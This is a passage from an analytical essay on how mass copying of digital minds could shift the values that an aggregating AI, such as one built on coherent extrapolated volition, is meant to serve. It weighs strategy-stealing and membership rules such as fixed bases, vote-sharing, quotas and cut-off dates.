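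For a recurring count, the view must therefore also assume that something stops the first majority from acting in time. The designers might have protected the freedom to copy as a basic right. The majority might think, even after reflection, that limits on reproduction are wrong. Or people might agree that copying should slow down but disagree so much about how that an AI which acts only on coherent wishes does nothing. Hardin's argument also combined an equal claim with an unlimited freedom to breed, and a society can keep the equal claim while giving up that freedom.

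The view is stronger if minds are counted only once, after a period of open copying. During that period no AI can yet restrain anyone, so there is no singleton, and Bostrom's argument about rival states fully applies. A country that restricted copying would lose weight in the count to countries that did not.

Bostrom does not recommend building a singleton based on this analysis. He warns that a singleton might reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

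### Clans that act as one body

A faction need not be tightly organized. Shulman argues, however, that competition among uploads would favor the self-sacrificing superorganisms described earlier.

Shulman expects superorganisms to be very productive because their members are willing to be deleted. A group could save a worker's state at its most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start again from the saved state. Because people's output varies so much with tiredness and boredom, Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads who cared about their own survival would resist both practices. If wages were barely enough to pay for hardware, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others, so Shulman expects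 superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

A country could forbid these practices, but Shulman thinks that economies of emulations might double in weeks, so a country that allowed the practices could soon dominate the rest. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes a retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace its losses.

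The required loyalty could develop even from self-interest. Suppose an upload plans to make two copies and cares equally about both. It will probably get more of what it wants if the copies also care about each other, so it has a reason to train them that way.

If Shulman is right, copies are much more likely to inherit and keep their makers' values, at least before idealization. Superorganisms would also be well placed to gain weight in an open count, because their members would accept short or empty lives that served only to add votes. Laws against this would be hard to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman note that personal punishment would not deter minds ready to sacrifice themselves, so penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

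Hanson disagrees with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He observes that both evolution and human organizations achieve strong loyalty in small groups, such as a team or a firm, but much less in a nation or a species. He takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain. As parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart. Constantly resetting workers to a single saved mind would avoid the drift but slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. The copy that is best on average may be worse than a specialist at every particular job.

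Hanson also thinks superorganisms are mostly unnecessary, because property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of coordination. An upload could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Such an agreement requires far less than total devotion to a group. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker might fill a whole range of jobs and coordinate somewhat better as a result, but he sees no reason to expect groups on the scale of a civilization.

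These objections have less force against an open count than against Shulman's economic forecast. Copies that exist only to be counted need only hold the right values when the AI examines them, so they do not have to specialize, innovate or even cooperate with one another. Hanson's points matter more over a long series of recounts, because the copies would then have to support themselves in varied jobs, which could make their values diverge.

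Shulman does not think superorganisms would necessarily be harmful. They could make a singleton easier to create, because rival groups could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors who return to a saved state after each inspection. He thinks this would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition but increase the danger of a singleton with bad values. He suggests choosing and training the earliest emulations carefully so that the groups descended from them have benevolent aims.

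### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and humanity never decided on the change.

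Assadi describes two ways in which competition could shape the long-term future. It could settle into a stable state that lasts indefinitely, or it could change what the leading actors value, so that any choices they later gain the power to make would reflect the altered values. An AI that computed its target after a long period of open copying would be a clear case of the second. Even if it idealized everyone's values perfectly, it would be idealizing values that copying had already selected.

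He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

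For example, someone who put these at 50%, 60% and 70% would get a lower bound of 21%. If they also expected a 10% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose control to AI first, the bound would fall to about 19%. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires being very confident about at least one of the conditions. He does not argue for any particular figure.

This bound does not capture open membership. A world-governing AI satisfies the first condition, so the bound falls to zero, but the drift can continue because each new mind still counts toward the AI's target values. Assadi allows for this in principle, since he says that a world government makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but does not guarantee it. A defensive advantage would not help much either. Assadi's example of such an advantage is the Andaman Islanders, some of whom remained hunter-gatherers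 because farmers could not reach them. An AI that governs everywhere by a single count leaves no such refuge unless its target provides for one.

Whether the result would be unchosen depends on what the designers knew. Assadi does not count competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market. Designers who adopted open membership without thinking about copying would have produced an evolutionary future by accident, but those who foresaw the drift and accepted it, perhaps because they thought new minds deserved an equal say, would have chosen it.

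Assadi also leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. His definition contains no value judgment, and he is cautious about trying to prevent one, since a world government could become a global tyranny that is very hard to remove.

Bostrom and Shulman come closest to stating the view in political terms, in their proposition, quoted earlier, that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates. They say only that the outcomes "may not be good", but they do not hedge the claim about electorates. However, they say they are not ready to endorse the document's propositions with confidence. The claim also covers only unregulated evolution, and they go on to suggest many kinds of regulation.

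They argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. This is Hardin's choice between the equal claim and the freedom to breed, applied to votes. An electorate could make this choice later, as long as supporters of the change still had enough votes to pass it. The same is true of an AI that counts repeatedly. If an AI counts only once and then acts permanently on the result, its designers would have to choose before the count.

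## The view that copying can serve any values

A faction can copy itself quickly without valuing copying for its own sake. Any faction that wants to shape the distant future has a reason to multiply first and pursue other aims later. If every faction does this equally well, growth rates no longer depend on values. The covariance in the Price equation is then zero, and the average that the AI serves does not change, however many minds there are.

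Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, makes the general argument and disputes that the future will tend toward "cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy". Suppose a woman wants a universe full of happy people and her rival wants one full of copies of himself. She would be foolish to start by making people happy while his descendants spread unchecked. Instead, she would gather resources as fast as he does, or join with others to stop him, and use her share to make people happy later. Christiano concludes that once people can build organizations or machines that expand because expansion is useful, natural selection should not favor any of them for their values.

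AI safety researchers call this idea strategy-stealing, a name from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Her extra mark would never hurt her. Applied to influence, the assumption is that if a plan brings one group lasting power, an equally large group with other aims can follow a matching plan and decide later how to use that power. If 1% of minds love copying, the other 99% could form 99 groups of the same size. If every group put the same effort into copying, the lovers of copying would still make up 1% of minds.

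Selection has historically favored some values over others, and Christiano offers two reasons. Animals do not plan for distant goals, so the ones that multiplied were those whose immediate drives happened to produce offspring. Humans can plan further ahead but pass on their values badly. For example, someone who wants a charitable foundation to last for generations has to keep hiring staff, and the foundation's values slowly drift back toward those of the people available to hire. Digital minds that planned well and copied themselves exactly would have neither problem.

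A reader asked Christiano why such stable planners would arrive before competition had changed people's values. He agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that his argument did not cover this. He thought people were more likely than not to handle the problem, but put the chance below 90%. A count of minds might well take place during that transition.

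### Spending now or later

Copying can serve other ends only if a faction is willing to postpone them. Suppose two factions start with equal numbers and equal hardware, and each can grow by 10% a year. One uses all its growth to make new minds, because it likes having them. The other spends a tenth of its growth on restoring wetlands, so it grows by 9%. With continuous growth, the wetland faction has 27% of the weight in the AI's target values after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. If it postpones the restoration until the AI has taken a single count of minds, it still has half.

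The faction can also restore more wetlands by waiting. A year of this spending lowers its weight by about a quarter of a percentage point, whether that year is the first or the last of the century before the count. But after 99 years of growth at 10%, the faction is about 20,000 times its original size, so spending in the last year pays for about 20,000 times as much restoration.

A similar argument applies to two civilizations spreading through space, one of which wants to fill star systems with people living rich lives while the other wants only to spread. Both need probes with engines, factories and large amounts of navigational data. An instruction to build happy societies at the end would add almost nothing to what the probes carry. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling ten billion light-years. That delay would eventually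 be decisive in an endless universe, but ours is expanding, and only a limited number of galaxies are close enough to reach. Once all of those are taken, the first civilization can start building happy societies in the star systems it holds.

Its plan works because the race ends and because it can keep what it has won. Both conditions also hold for a faction under a single count, provided the AI sticks to the result. If the count recurs, a faction that turns to its wetlands after one count has less weight at the next. As long as growth continues, the faction can always achieve more by waiting another year, so it never turns to its wetlands. An observer could not distinguish it from a faction with replicator values.

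Its weight would still do some good between counts, because the AI acts on the combined target and might restore some wetlands itself. However, the land and energy used to run voters cannot be used for anything else.

The pressure eases if growth stops and property is secure. If a faction then gives up a tenth of its machines to pay for wetlands, its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there, because the loss no longer compounds. But property might not be secure. Bostrom considers a similar plan, in which people invest first and enjoy the proceeds later, and worries that more powerful competitors would rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. He also says that in a long struggle for resources, some minds might survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed".

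### What the race costs

When equal factions all copy at full speed, none gains on the others, but each still pays for the hardware. Economists often model such races as contests in which each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. Suppose full control of the target is worth V to each faction. A faction that spends x on copies against a rival's y gains Vx/(x + y) − x. When both spend V/4, neither can gain by changing its spending, and together they spend half the value of the prize. With n equal factions, the total is V(n − 1)/n, which is 90% of the prize for ten factions.

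Every faction would gain from an agreement to copy less, but each would gain more by breaking it. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their motives. Factions that could do this might keep their shares without racing to copy themselves.

The damage done by the race also affects who wins it. Shares of weight always add up to 100%, so one faction's gain is another's loss, and matching a rival's strategy works well for keeping a share. But matching a rival doesn't undo the damage to the rest of the world. The wetland faction dislikes data centers and power plants whoever builds them, so it has a reason to stop building sooner than a faction that cares only about copies. In the contest model, if this makes each copy seem twice as expensive to the wetland faction, it buys half as many as its rival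 and gets a third of the weight. It could match its rival only by destroying more of what it wants to protect.

### From heads to hardware

Strategy-stealing compares groups with equal resources, but if the original rule gave every person an equal say, copying can replace it with a say in proportion to property. Suppose a tenth of the population owns 80% of the computers, and everyone fills their machines with copies of themselves. If the copies vastly outnumber the original people, that tenth ends up with about 80% of the weight, even though nobody was slow to copy or changed their values.

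Even perfect instrumental copying therefore preserves the founders' mix of values only if each faction's share of the hardware matches its share of the people. A wealthy minority with unusual views would increase its share of the population, and a poor majority would have to copy faster than everyone else to maintain its share.

Late access has a similar effect. If the number of minds can double monthly, a faction that gets the technology a year after its rival starts with 1/4,096 as many minds. The gap does not close while both grow at the same rate, although it may close later if both fill fixed amounts of hardware. People in a country that bans emulation, or whose religion forbids brain scans, could fall behind before anyone announced that minds would be counted.

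### Aims that cannot wait

Christiano does expect selection to favor patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it, and may use their political power to shape the next century instead of winning victories today. Over time, he thinks, wishes about one's own life would lose out to wishes about what society looks like in the long run.

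This would be a large change in an AI's target, because Christiano thinks most of what people want today concerns their own near future. Someone who mainly wants the AI to keep her comfortable has little reason to spend resources on influencing a count decades away. Christiano is fairly relaxed about the change. He expects a mixture of humanity's long-term interests to be worse than his own values, by his own judgment, by perhaps a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. People whose hopes are mostly for themselves and their families might judge it differently.

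Selection among humans does not seem to have produced anything close to unlimited patience. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, hypothesizes that human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so no mutation that changes them could spread. From this he derives a long-term real interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit one generation away is worth half as much as the same benefit now. A natural explanation for the halving is that a child carries only half of each parent's genes. Exact copying avoids this loss, so selection among copies might favor much greater patience than selection among humans did.

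The difference could leave ordinary people with much less weight. Suppose a faction discounts the future by 2% a year and has to pay for its copies a century before the AI acts. The prize is then worth about 14% as much to it as to an equally wealthy faction that does not discount. In the contest model, the discounting faction gets 12% of the weight.

But patience does not guarantee influence. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that people with short horizons can shape the distant future without trying to, as when they redesign an institution for their own benefit. The copies of Hanson's contract lawyer, for example, would give her values more weight in the AI's target even if she didn't know that copies were being counted.

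### Scruples about the means

A faction that wants wetlands can put off acting on that wish until after the count, but a faction that objects to copying has to set its objection aside when it makes a copy.

Some people would think it wrong to create a person just to gain a vote, so they could not compete. Others might accept it if each new mind had a decent life and a guarantee against deletion. Suppose these conditions mean that each mind takes a quarter more resources, which lowers their faction's growth from 10% to 8% a year. If the faction started with the same weight as one that has no such rule, it would have 12% of the weight after a century. If it postponed the decent lives until after the count, it would be doing what it considers wrong, although it might tell itself that it would compensate the copies later.

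Crawford divides people who care strongly about the future into fanatics, such as religious extremists or ethnic supremacists, and people whose values are roughly like Christiano's. He expects the second group to be more reluctant to take radical or irreversible steps, because they pay more attention to the scale of possible harm, know how uncertain the consequences are, and doubt whether they would endorse their present values after reflection. If he is right, the people who most want an AI to idealize their values before acting on them may be among the slowest to multiply.

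Crawford's model uses the replicator equation and at first gives every person the same influence, which he notes would fit an AI that weighted everyone's values equally. In one example, the first group starts at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, one group of fanatics starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. Crawford doesn't specify the unit of time. The first group rises to just over 20% as it outgrows the indifferent majority, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Under the same equation, its share is about 1% by the twentieth time step. Both groups care about the future, so patience alone does not determine which group's values the AI's target would reflect.

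Crawford does not claim that fanatics will keep such an advantage. He gives a second example in which ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink the rest of the time. The steady group comes to outnumber them even though one of them is always growing faster. He also thinks that less fanatical people may gain influence by being better at compromise and at judging what works. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to estimate these rates, which leaves the strategy-stealing assumption unproven rather than refuted.

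### Values that lose their point in bulk

Some people value living in a small group. The members of a village of 300, for example, might care most about a life in which everyone knows everyone else. If each villager were copied a million times, nearly all of the copies would be unable to live that way. The village could still compete if its copies were content to live in a data center and vote for a village they would never see. They would have to want the village to exist, and not only want to live in it themselves.

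The same distinction applies to a person who wants to be one of a kind, a family that wants its land to stay with its own descendants, or a religious order that considers solitude essential. Copies can promote a value about how the world should be from anywhere, but if the value concerns the holder's own life, copying either defeats it or gives each copy a separate claim. For example, a thousand copies of someone who wants to own a particular house would all compete for that house.

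Any mind can want more happiness, more knowledge or more copies without hindering other minds that want the same thing. Counting every created mind would therefore favor impersonal and scalable values over local and personal ones, even among factions with equal patience and hardware.

### When copying becomes the aim

The view also assumes that minds that multiply for centuries to serve some other purpose will keep that purpose. Christiano observes that organizations that value expansion for its own sake have found it easier to expand, while others struggle to expand without compromising their values. He expects better planners to overcome this difficulty, while Hanson expects the opposite.

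Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that with enough further selection our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He argues that in varied and changing environments, a mind with this one simple aim would be better at working out what to do than one with the messy mix of habits and desires that humans have. He thinks the prediction holds for artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any government. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favor those who were good at winning its approval.

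The disagreement depends partly on how well minds plan. A perfect planner that wants wetlands in a thousand years makes the same choices today as one that wants copies, so selection favors neither. A real planner that wants wetlands may lose a little time weighing its purposes or be tempted to spend early. If this lowers its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, its odds take about 690 years to halve. That would hardly matter if minds were counted once in the near future, but it would eventually decide the outcome if they were recounted forever.

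A purpose that never affects behavior could fade even if the minds that hold it multiply as fast as others. Assadi compares goals that no longer help in competition to the feet that the ancestors of whales lost. Suppose that each year 1% of the minds that copy for the sake of wetlands come to value copying itself, and none change back. After a century, 37% of them still want wetlands. Bostrom points out that preserving a population's values would require equally many minds to change in the other direction.

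Before a single count, a faction could reverse this by filling its machines with copies of its founders from a saved state, even if its working members' values had changed. But the working members control the machines, so they would have to agree. If most of them already valued copying for its own sake, they would have little reason to give their votes to minds that still cared about wetlands.

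## The view that membership rules can stop the drift

A faction gains nothing by filling a data center with new minds if those minds add no weight to the AI's target. Designers could therefore change the rule about who counts and leave the wish to multiply alone. One such rule is the fixed base in Yudkowsky's proposal for CEV. Shulman and Bostrom suggest others for societies that include digital minds, though applying those rules to an AI's target is an inference.

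### A base closed at a set date

A base fixed at a certain date excludes any mind created later, so copying after that date adds no weight. Arbital explains why Yudkowsky would start with living humans only, in response to people who would include more minds, such as other mammals or the dead. The explanation doesn't mention copies, but much of it applies to them.

One reason to limit the base to everyone now alive is that the group is an obvious choice. It includes everybody who could object to the project, so people can agree on it without first fighting over whose values matter. A second reason is that the base can extend its concern to others. If people would want to protect animals after reflection, the AI will protect them even though animals are not in the base, and a small minority that cares intensely may be enough. A third is that the base can later correct the mistake of leaving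 a group out, but wrongly including one is hard to undo because that group will help decide everything that follows, including whether it stays.

The third reason is especially strong for copies, since a billion copies admitted by mistake could outvote the people who wanted to correct the mistake. Other parts of the explanation apply less well to copies. Arbital warns that idealized animals might have very strange wishes, but an emulation of an ordinary person should have wishes about as human as the original's. Arbital would also count young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no influence over the project, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. That reason also applies to minds created after the cut-off.

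Where to draw the line may also be less obvious than it looks. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines a rich woman who wants people weighted by their present influence, an old-fashioned man who would count everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children who would count future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these boundaries, or Yudkowsky's, is obvious enough to settle the argument. If emulations already existed when the designers drew the line, they could argue for yet another one.

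Closing the base stops factions from creating votes, but they can still try to win over the people who have them. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make humans easier to persuade and digital minds easier to reprogram. The AI could guard against this by using each member's values as they stood at the cut-off, but it would then need a good record of eight billion minds from that date.

### When members vote on new members

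The first base does not have to be final, since its members' combined volition may admit others later. In 2004, Yudkowsky gave the example of extending citizenship to chimpanzees. The base could also shrink. He allows that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. The base would then resemble a club whose members decide who belongs, and economists have studied how such clubs change.

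Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, in *Voting for Voters*, model a society that lasts for a known number of rounds and admits any candidate who gets a single member's vote. In one two-round example, both founders like a candidate, Ada, who likes Bo, whom the founders dislike. A founder gains one point for each round spent with someone he likes and loses slightly more than one for each round with someone he dislikes. If the founders admit Ada at once, each gains two points but loses a little over one when she votes Bo in for the second round. If they wait until the last round to admit her, each gains one point and Bo never joins. They therefore delay admitting Ada, although both like her.

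An AI that recounts indefinitely has no last round. Suppose Ada would also bring in a second person whom the founders dislike. If the founders admit Ada now, each gains one point in the first round and loses at least one in every later round. Unless the founders care very little about the future, they never admit her. Ada might be an emulation whom everyone trusts but who thinks every mind deserves a vote. The founders would shut her out because of that belief, even if they valued her opinion on everything else.

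Barberà and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if everyone likes the friends of their friends. Exact copies come close to meeting this condition, because they tend to like whomever their original likes. A faction that controls admissions can therefore let in its own copies without fear. If a bare majority is enough to admit new members, a bloc with 51% of the fixed base could vote in as many copies of itself as its hardware can run, while keeping out the minority's copies.

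A low threshold for admission can open the base to everyone. If one vote is enough and there are at least two founders, one equilibrium of the model is for every founder to vote for every candidate, since no founder alone can keep anyone out. In another example, three founders all invite their friends early, though all three would do better if nobody invited anyone until the last round. One founder gains by bringing in his four friends at once, even though they will admit three people he dislikes. Since those three are then coming anyway, the second founder has less to lose by inviting his own friends, and after that the third has nothing to lose.

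Majority votes may produce a chain of changes that no single electorate wanted. Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, supposes that candidates join in a fixed order and that those who join later prefer larger clubs. A majority can enlarge the club to the size it likes best, but the enlarged club has a different majority, which may want to enlarge it again. Roberts proves that, under these assumptions, the club's size always moves in one direction and eventually stops changing. The median voter, the member in the middle of the joining order, decides each step.

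The club may stop at a size that its median voter dislikes. Suppose a club has 14 members and its median voter would prefer 13, but a club of 13 would then shrink to 11. In Roberts's example, this voter loses one unit of satisfaction per period if the club stays at 14. If it moves to 13, the voter loses nothing for one period and four units in every period afterwards. The voter will therefore keep the club at 14 unless the next period matters less than a quarter as much as the present one. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), who build on Roberts's work, also find that an arrangement can last because the alternatives people prefer would not last.

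Whether a club tends to grow or shrink depends on how its size affects the value of membership. When members share the cost of something everyone can enjoy, Roberts finds that the median voter always wants more members. The club can then grow in several steps, with each step except the last larger than the one before. When members prefer exclusivity, as in some partnerships and trade unions, the median voter wants to cut the club in half. If expelling members is easy, the remaining members then halve the club again.

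A say in an AI's target is exclusive in that each member's share rises when others leave. Expulsion could also do a member great harm by permanently removing all their say in the future. In Roberts's model, cuts to the membership can stop when expulsion is harmful enough, because the median voter sees that the next cut would remove him too. Members of the base might protect a minority for the same reason, if they expected to be in a minority themselves one day.

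Roberts's result depends on ranking everyone along a single line. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) shows that when voters may care about several issues, the possible changes to the franchise can form cycles of any length. An AI that let its base vote on membership after every recount might then never settle on a target.

Idealized members would presumably look ahead, as the voters in these models do, but ordinary people who set the rules before the AI exists might not. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) studies voters who simply prefer whichever of two candidates has an opinion closer to their own. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, and candidates are drawn uniformly at random from that range. Under majority rule, a growing group ends up with the same distribution of opinions, centered on 0.5, whatever its founders believed, so the supply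 of candidates determines the result. If one faction made most of the candidates, the group would presumably drift toward that faction.

A founder's veto may not prevent the drift. Alon and colleagues place a founder at 1 on a scale of opinions from 0 to 1. The group considers only the candidate nearer to the founder in each pair, and admits that candidate if a large enough fraction of members, say 60%, prefers them to the other. The candidate then gets in only if the midpoint between the two candidates is below the opinion of the member at the 40th percentile. At least half of those admitted have opinions below that member's, so the 40th percentile moves down, and the next candidates have to be lower still. Eventually the group admits only people close to 0.

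Requiring unanimity has a similar flaw in a growing group, because everyone prefers the same candidate only when both candidates are near the same extreme. Supermajorities work better if the group has a fixed number of seats and newcomers replace members who leave. Alon and colleagues find that such a group can move arbitrarily far from where it began under a bare majority. Requiring even one more vote limits how far it can move.

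The base could also lock its membership rule. Yudkowsky guesses that the system that replaces his initial design will have a bill of rights, which might bind every later system even if people changed their minds. Such a lock would end the sequence of votes, but it would also make any unjust exclusion permanent. The base would also face little outside pressure to extend membership. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* notes that, by one explanation, past elites widened the franchise to prevent revolt. A base with a very powerful AI on its side would have little to fear from the minds it left out.

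### One vote shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. Suppose a woman with one vote makes 999 copies. Each of the thousand minds then has a thousandth of a vote. If one copy makes nine more, its thousandth is split equally among the ten. The group's total stays at one vote however many copies are made, so copying doesn't change the AI's target.

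They argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans who could duplicate themselves, it may be acceptable for digital minds too. (Some methods of combining votes also resist duplicates without a membership rule.)

How a family splits its vote matters once copies disagree. Suppose the woman makes one copy, they quarrel, and the copy makes 998 more. If the whole family shares one vote equally, the original has a thousandth of it and the copy's side has the rest. This rule stops selection for copying between families but not within them. If each mind instead shares only its own portion with the copies it makes, the original keeps half a vote however many copies the other side makes.

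Altered copies raise the question of when a copy becomes a new person with a full vote. If the AI decides by measuring similarity, a faction could change its copies' childhood memories and taste in music until they count as new people, while leaving their politics untouched. The 999 copies would then add 999 votes. If the AI decides by ancestry alone, a copy that has lived apart for 50 years and disagrees with the original about everything would still have a thousandth of a vote.

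Newly designed minds have no original to share a vote with, so the natural extension is to make designers share their votes with the minds they create. Five people who build 10,000 minds would then divide five votes among 10,005. This blocks the drift, but it leaves a designed mind with almost no say because of how it came to exist, while a human child eventually gets a full vote.

Companies are harder still, since a company has no vote to share. If its minds got full votes, a faction could hire a company to make them. If they got none, a large part of the population might have no say. The shareholders could share their votes instead, but suppose 10,000 of them own a firm that makes a million customer-service minds. Each shareholder's vote would then cover 101 minds, including the shareholder's own, and someone might lose 99% of her influence because her pension fund invested in the firm.

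Copies should share the vote of whoever makes them, not the vote of the person copied, because minds can be stolen. Suppose a thief copies an opponent's mind, changes its values and runs 999 copies of the result. If these copies shared the opponent's vote, the thief would control nearly all of it. If they had to share the thief's vote, the thief would gain no votes. Shulman and Bostrom's wording already places this burden on the creator.

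### Quotas and bonds

Another approach is to limit how many minds people create. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They expect society would then restrict reproduction, if only to keep its welfare system solvent. The state might ration permits or require parents to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs.

A quota that applies equally to every mind slows the drift without stopping it. Suppose each mind may create one other every 30 years, and the new minds get the same right. A faction that uses its whole quota grows by about 3.3% a year. If it starts at one in a million and the rest of the population stays constant, it takes a little over 400 years to reach half the weight, compared with 20 months if it doubled every month.

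A stricter quota would give one permit to each person alive at the start and none to anyone created later. A faction could then at most double in size, so one that started at one part in a million of the population could never exceed about two parts in a million. This works only if people cannot sell their permits. A rich faction of 8,000 that bought a tenth of eight billion permits could create 800 million minds, which would be 5% of the population once everyone had used their permits.

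Bonds have a different effect, because they limit copying to those who can pay. Shulman and Bostrom propose them to protect the welfare system, and a bond that covers a mind's needs would do that. But this bond would be smallest for the minds that cost least to run, so a faction would still gain by designing very cheap voters. A bond meant to protect the AI's target would have to reflect a new mind's influence, which is the same whether the mind is cheap or expensive to run. Wealthy factions would still find it easier to pay.

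Bostrom and Shulman give another reason to regulate reproduction. Firms and states that create minds may lack the sympathy that parents normally feel, so the law should prevent them from creating minds whose lives would not be good enough. Such a law would also raise the minimum cost of a vote. But a country with quotas or costly standards would be outcompeted by one without them, so a treaty or a singleton would have to enforce these rules.

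### Newcomers built to support the arrangement

The founders could influence what new minds want instead of limiting their number. Shulman and Bostrom consider how humans and animals could keep their protections when digital minds greatly outnumber them. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of digital minds who live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and design later generations to want the same. Selection would then favor the arrangement because most minds would support it.

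A large head start does not last long against a faction that can copy freely. Suppose the founders create 800 billion supporters, a hundred for each person alive. A faction that begins with 8,000 minds and doubles every month would match everyone else in about 27 months, compared with 20 if the supporters didn't exist. The supporters would have to keep multiplying as fast as any rival, or use their majority to restrict copying before they lost it.

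Shulman and Bostrom are thinking of minds that uphold certain rights and privileges for existing humans. A mind could do this sincerely and still differ from humans about art, religion or what to do with distant galaxies. If the AI averaged everyone's values, 800 billion such minds would preserve human property while moving most of the rest of the target toward their own tastes. To prevent this, the founders would have to make these minds share human values more generally, or defer to humans on every question the target covers.

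One objection is that a mind's consent means little if someone built the mind to give it. Shulman and Bostrom compare the proposal to raising children. Parents try to pass on their values through education and conversation, but many people would object if parents fixed a child's loyalties by altering the child's genes before birth, because this bypasses the child's own judgment.

They offer two replies. First, parents can leave a human embryo to develop naturally, but a programmer may have no such default. Someone has to choose a digital mind's preferences, so it seems reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper wishes that clash with the ones her parents gave her, and might suffer guilt or frustration as a result. A digital mind might be more unified, or its makers might add respect for humans lightly enough to leave it free to live its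 own life.

The first reply shows that choosing is unavoidable, but not that the chooser is entitled to benefit from the choice. An executor has to divide an estate somehow, but that doesn't entitle him to keep it. The second reply deals with harm to the new mind, but even a contented mind may have reason to complain that its makers used it. Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot fully evaluate these concerns. In their later propositions, they hold that designing an AI with specific motives is not generally wrong, but that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered that consent.

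A milder rule in those propositions is to prefer creating minds whose wishes do not strongly conflict with the existing population's. This leaves newcomers free to disagree on many questions, but it slows the drift less than engineered support would, because small differences can still add up when there are many newcomers.

The founders would also find it awkward to condemn factions for using the same method. A group that fills a data center with loyal voters and a government that creates loyal citizens both create minds to gain support. The difference has to be in what those minds support, how well they live, or who authorized their creation.

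### Cut-off dates and the rush to beat them

A closed base needs a cutoff date. If the designers announce a future date, factions have a reason to rush to make copies before then, even if they dislike copying.

The designers could reply by setting the date in the past. If they announced in June that only minds that existed in January would count, nobody could respond by making more. None of the writers discussed here proposes exactly this, but Bostrom and Shulman come close when they suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, partly to remove the incentive to make them. The copies would have the same moral status as similar minds with a different origin, but fewer votes.

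A backdated cut-off stops a rush to copy after the announcement, but factions that expect a cut-off someday still have a reason to copy now, in case the date falls after their copies are created. The designers could weaken this motive by committing early to a rule, for example that no copy made after the first successful emulation will ever count separately. Early commitment is also easier politically, because once copies are a majority of voters, they are unlikely to approve a date that excludes them.

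The date would also exclude minds that nobody made for political reasons, including every child born between January and June. Designers could admit human children and exclude copies, but then they would again need a way to classify designed minds. The base could later vote to admit the excluded minds, so factions might keep copying in the hope of such a vote.

Stored minds create another loophole. Saving an emulation on a disk takes far less hardware than running it, so a faction might store a billion copies before the cut-off date and run them afterwards. Arbital would count frozen patients whom doctors could one day revive, and a stored emulation seems to have a similar claim. The designers would have to require that a mind had run by the cut-off date, or combine the cut-off with vote-sharing so that the billion stored copies shared one vote.

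### Who checks what runs on private hardware

These rules require different amounts of surveillance. A base limited to humans alive at a set date needs little more than a reliable list. Anyone can run copies in secret, but those copies are not on the list and gain nothing by staying hidden. Vote-sharing requires more surveillance because the AI has to know where each mind came from. A faction might present a thousand copies as a thousand unrelated minds, perhaps after altering them and forging their histories. The AI could require minds that ask for a vote to prove their origins, but then an honest mind that had lost its records would go uncounted.

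A quota needs the most surveillance if it is meant to prevent copying, not only to deny votes to illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any computer that could house a digital mind, including privately owned ones. They are concerned about abuse as well as votes. Someone could create, imprison or torture a mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, so they compare the necessary oversight to child protection services.

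They suggest reducing the intrusion by having a digital mind inspect a private computer with full access, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. If its source code were public, everyone could check how it worked.

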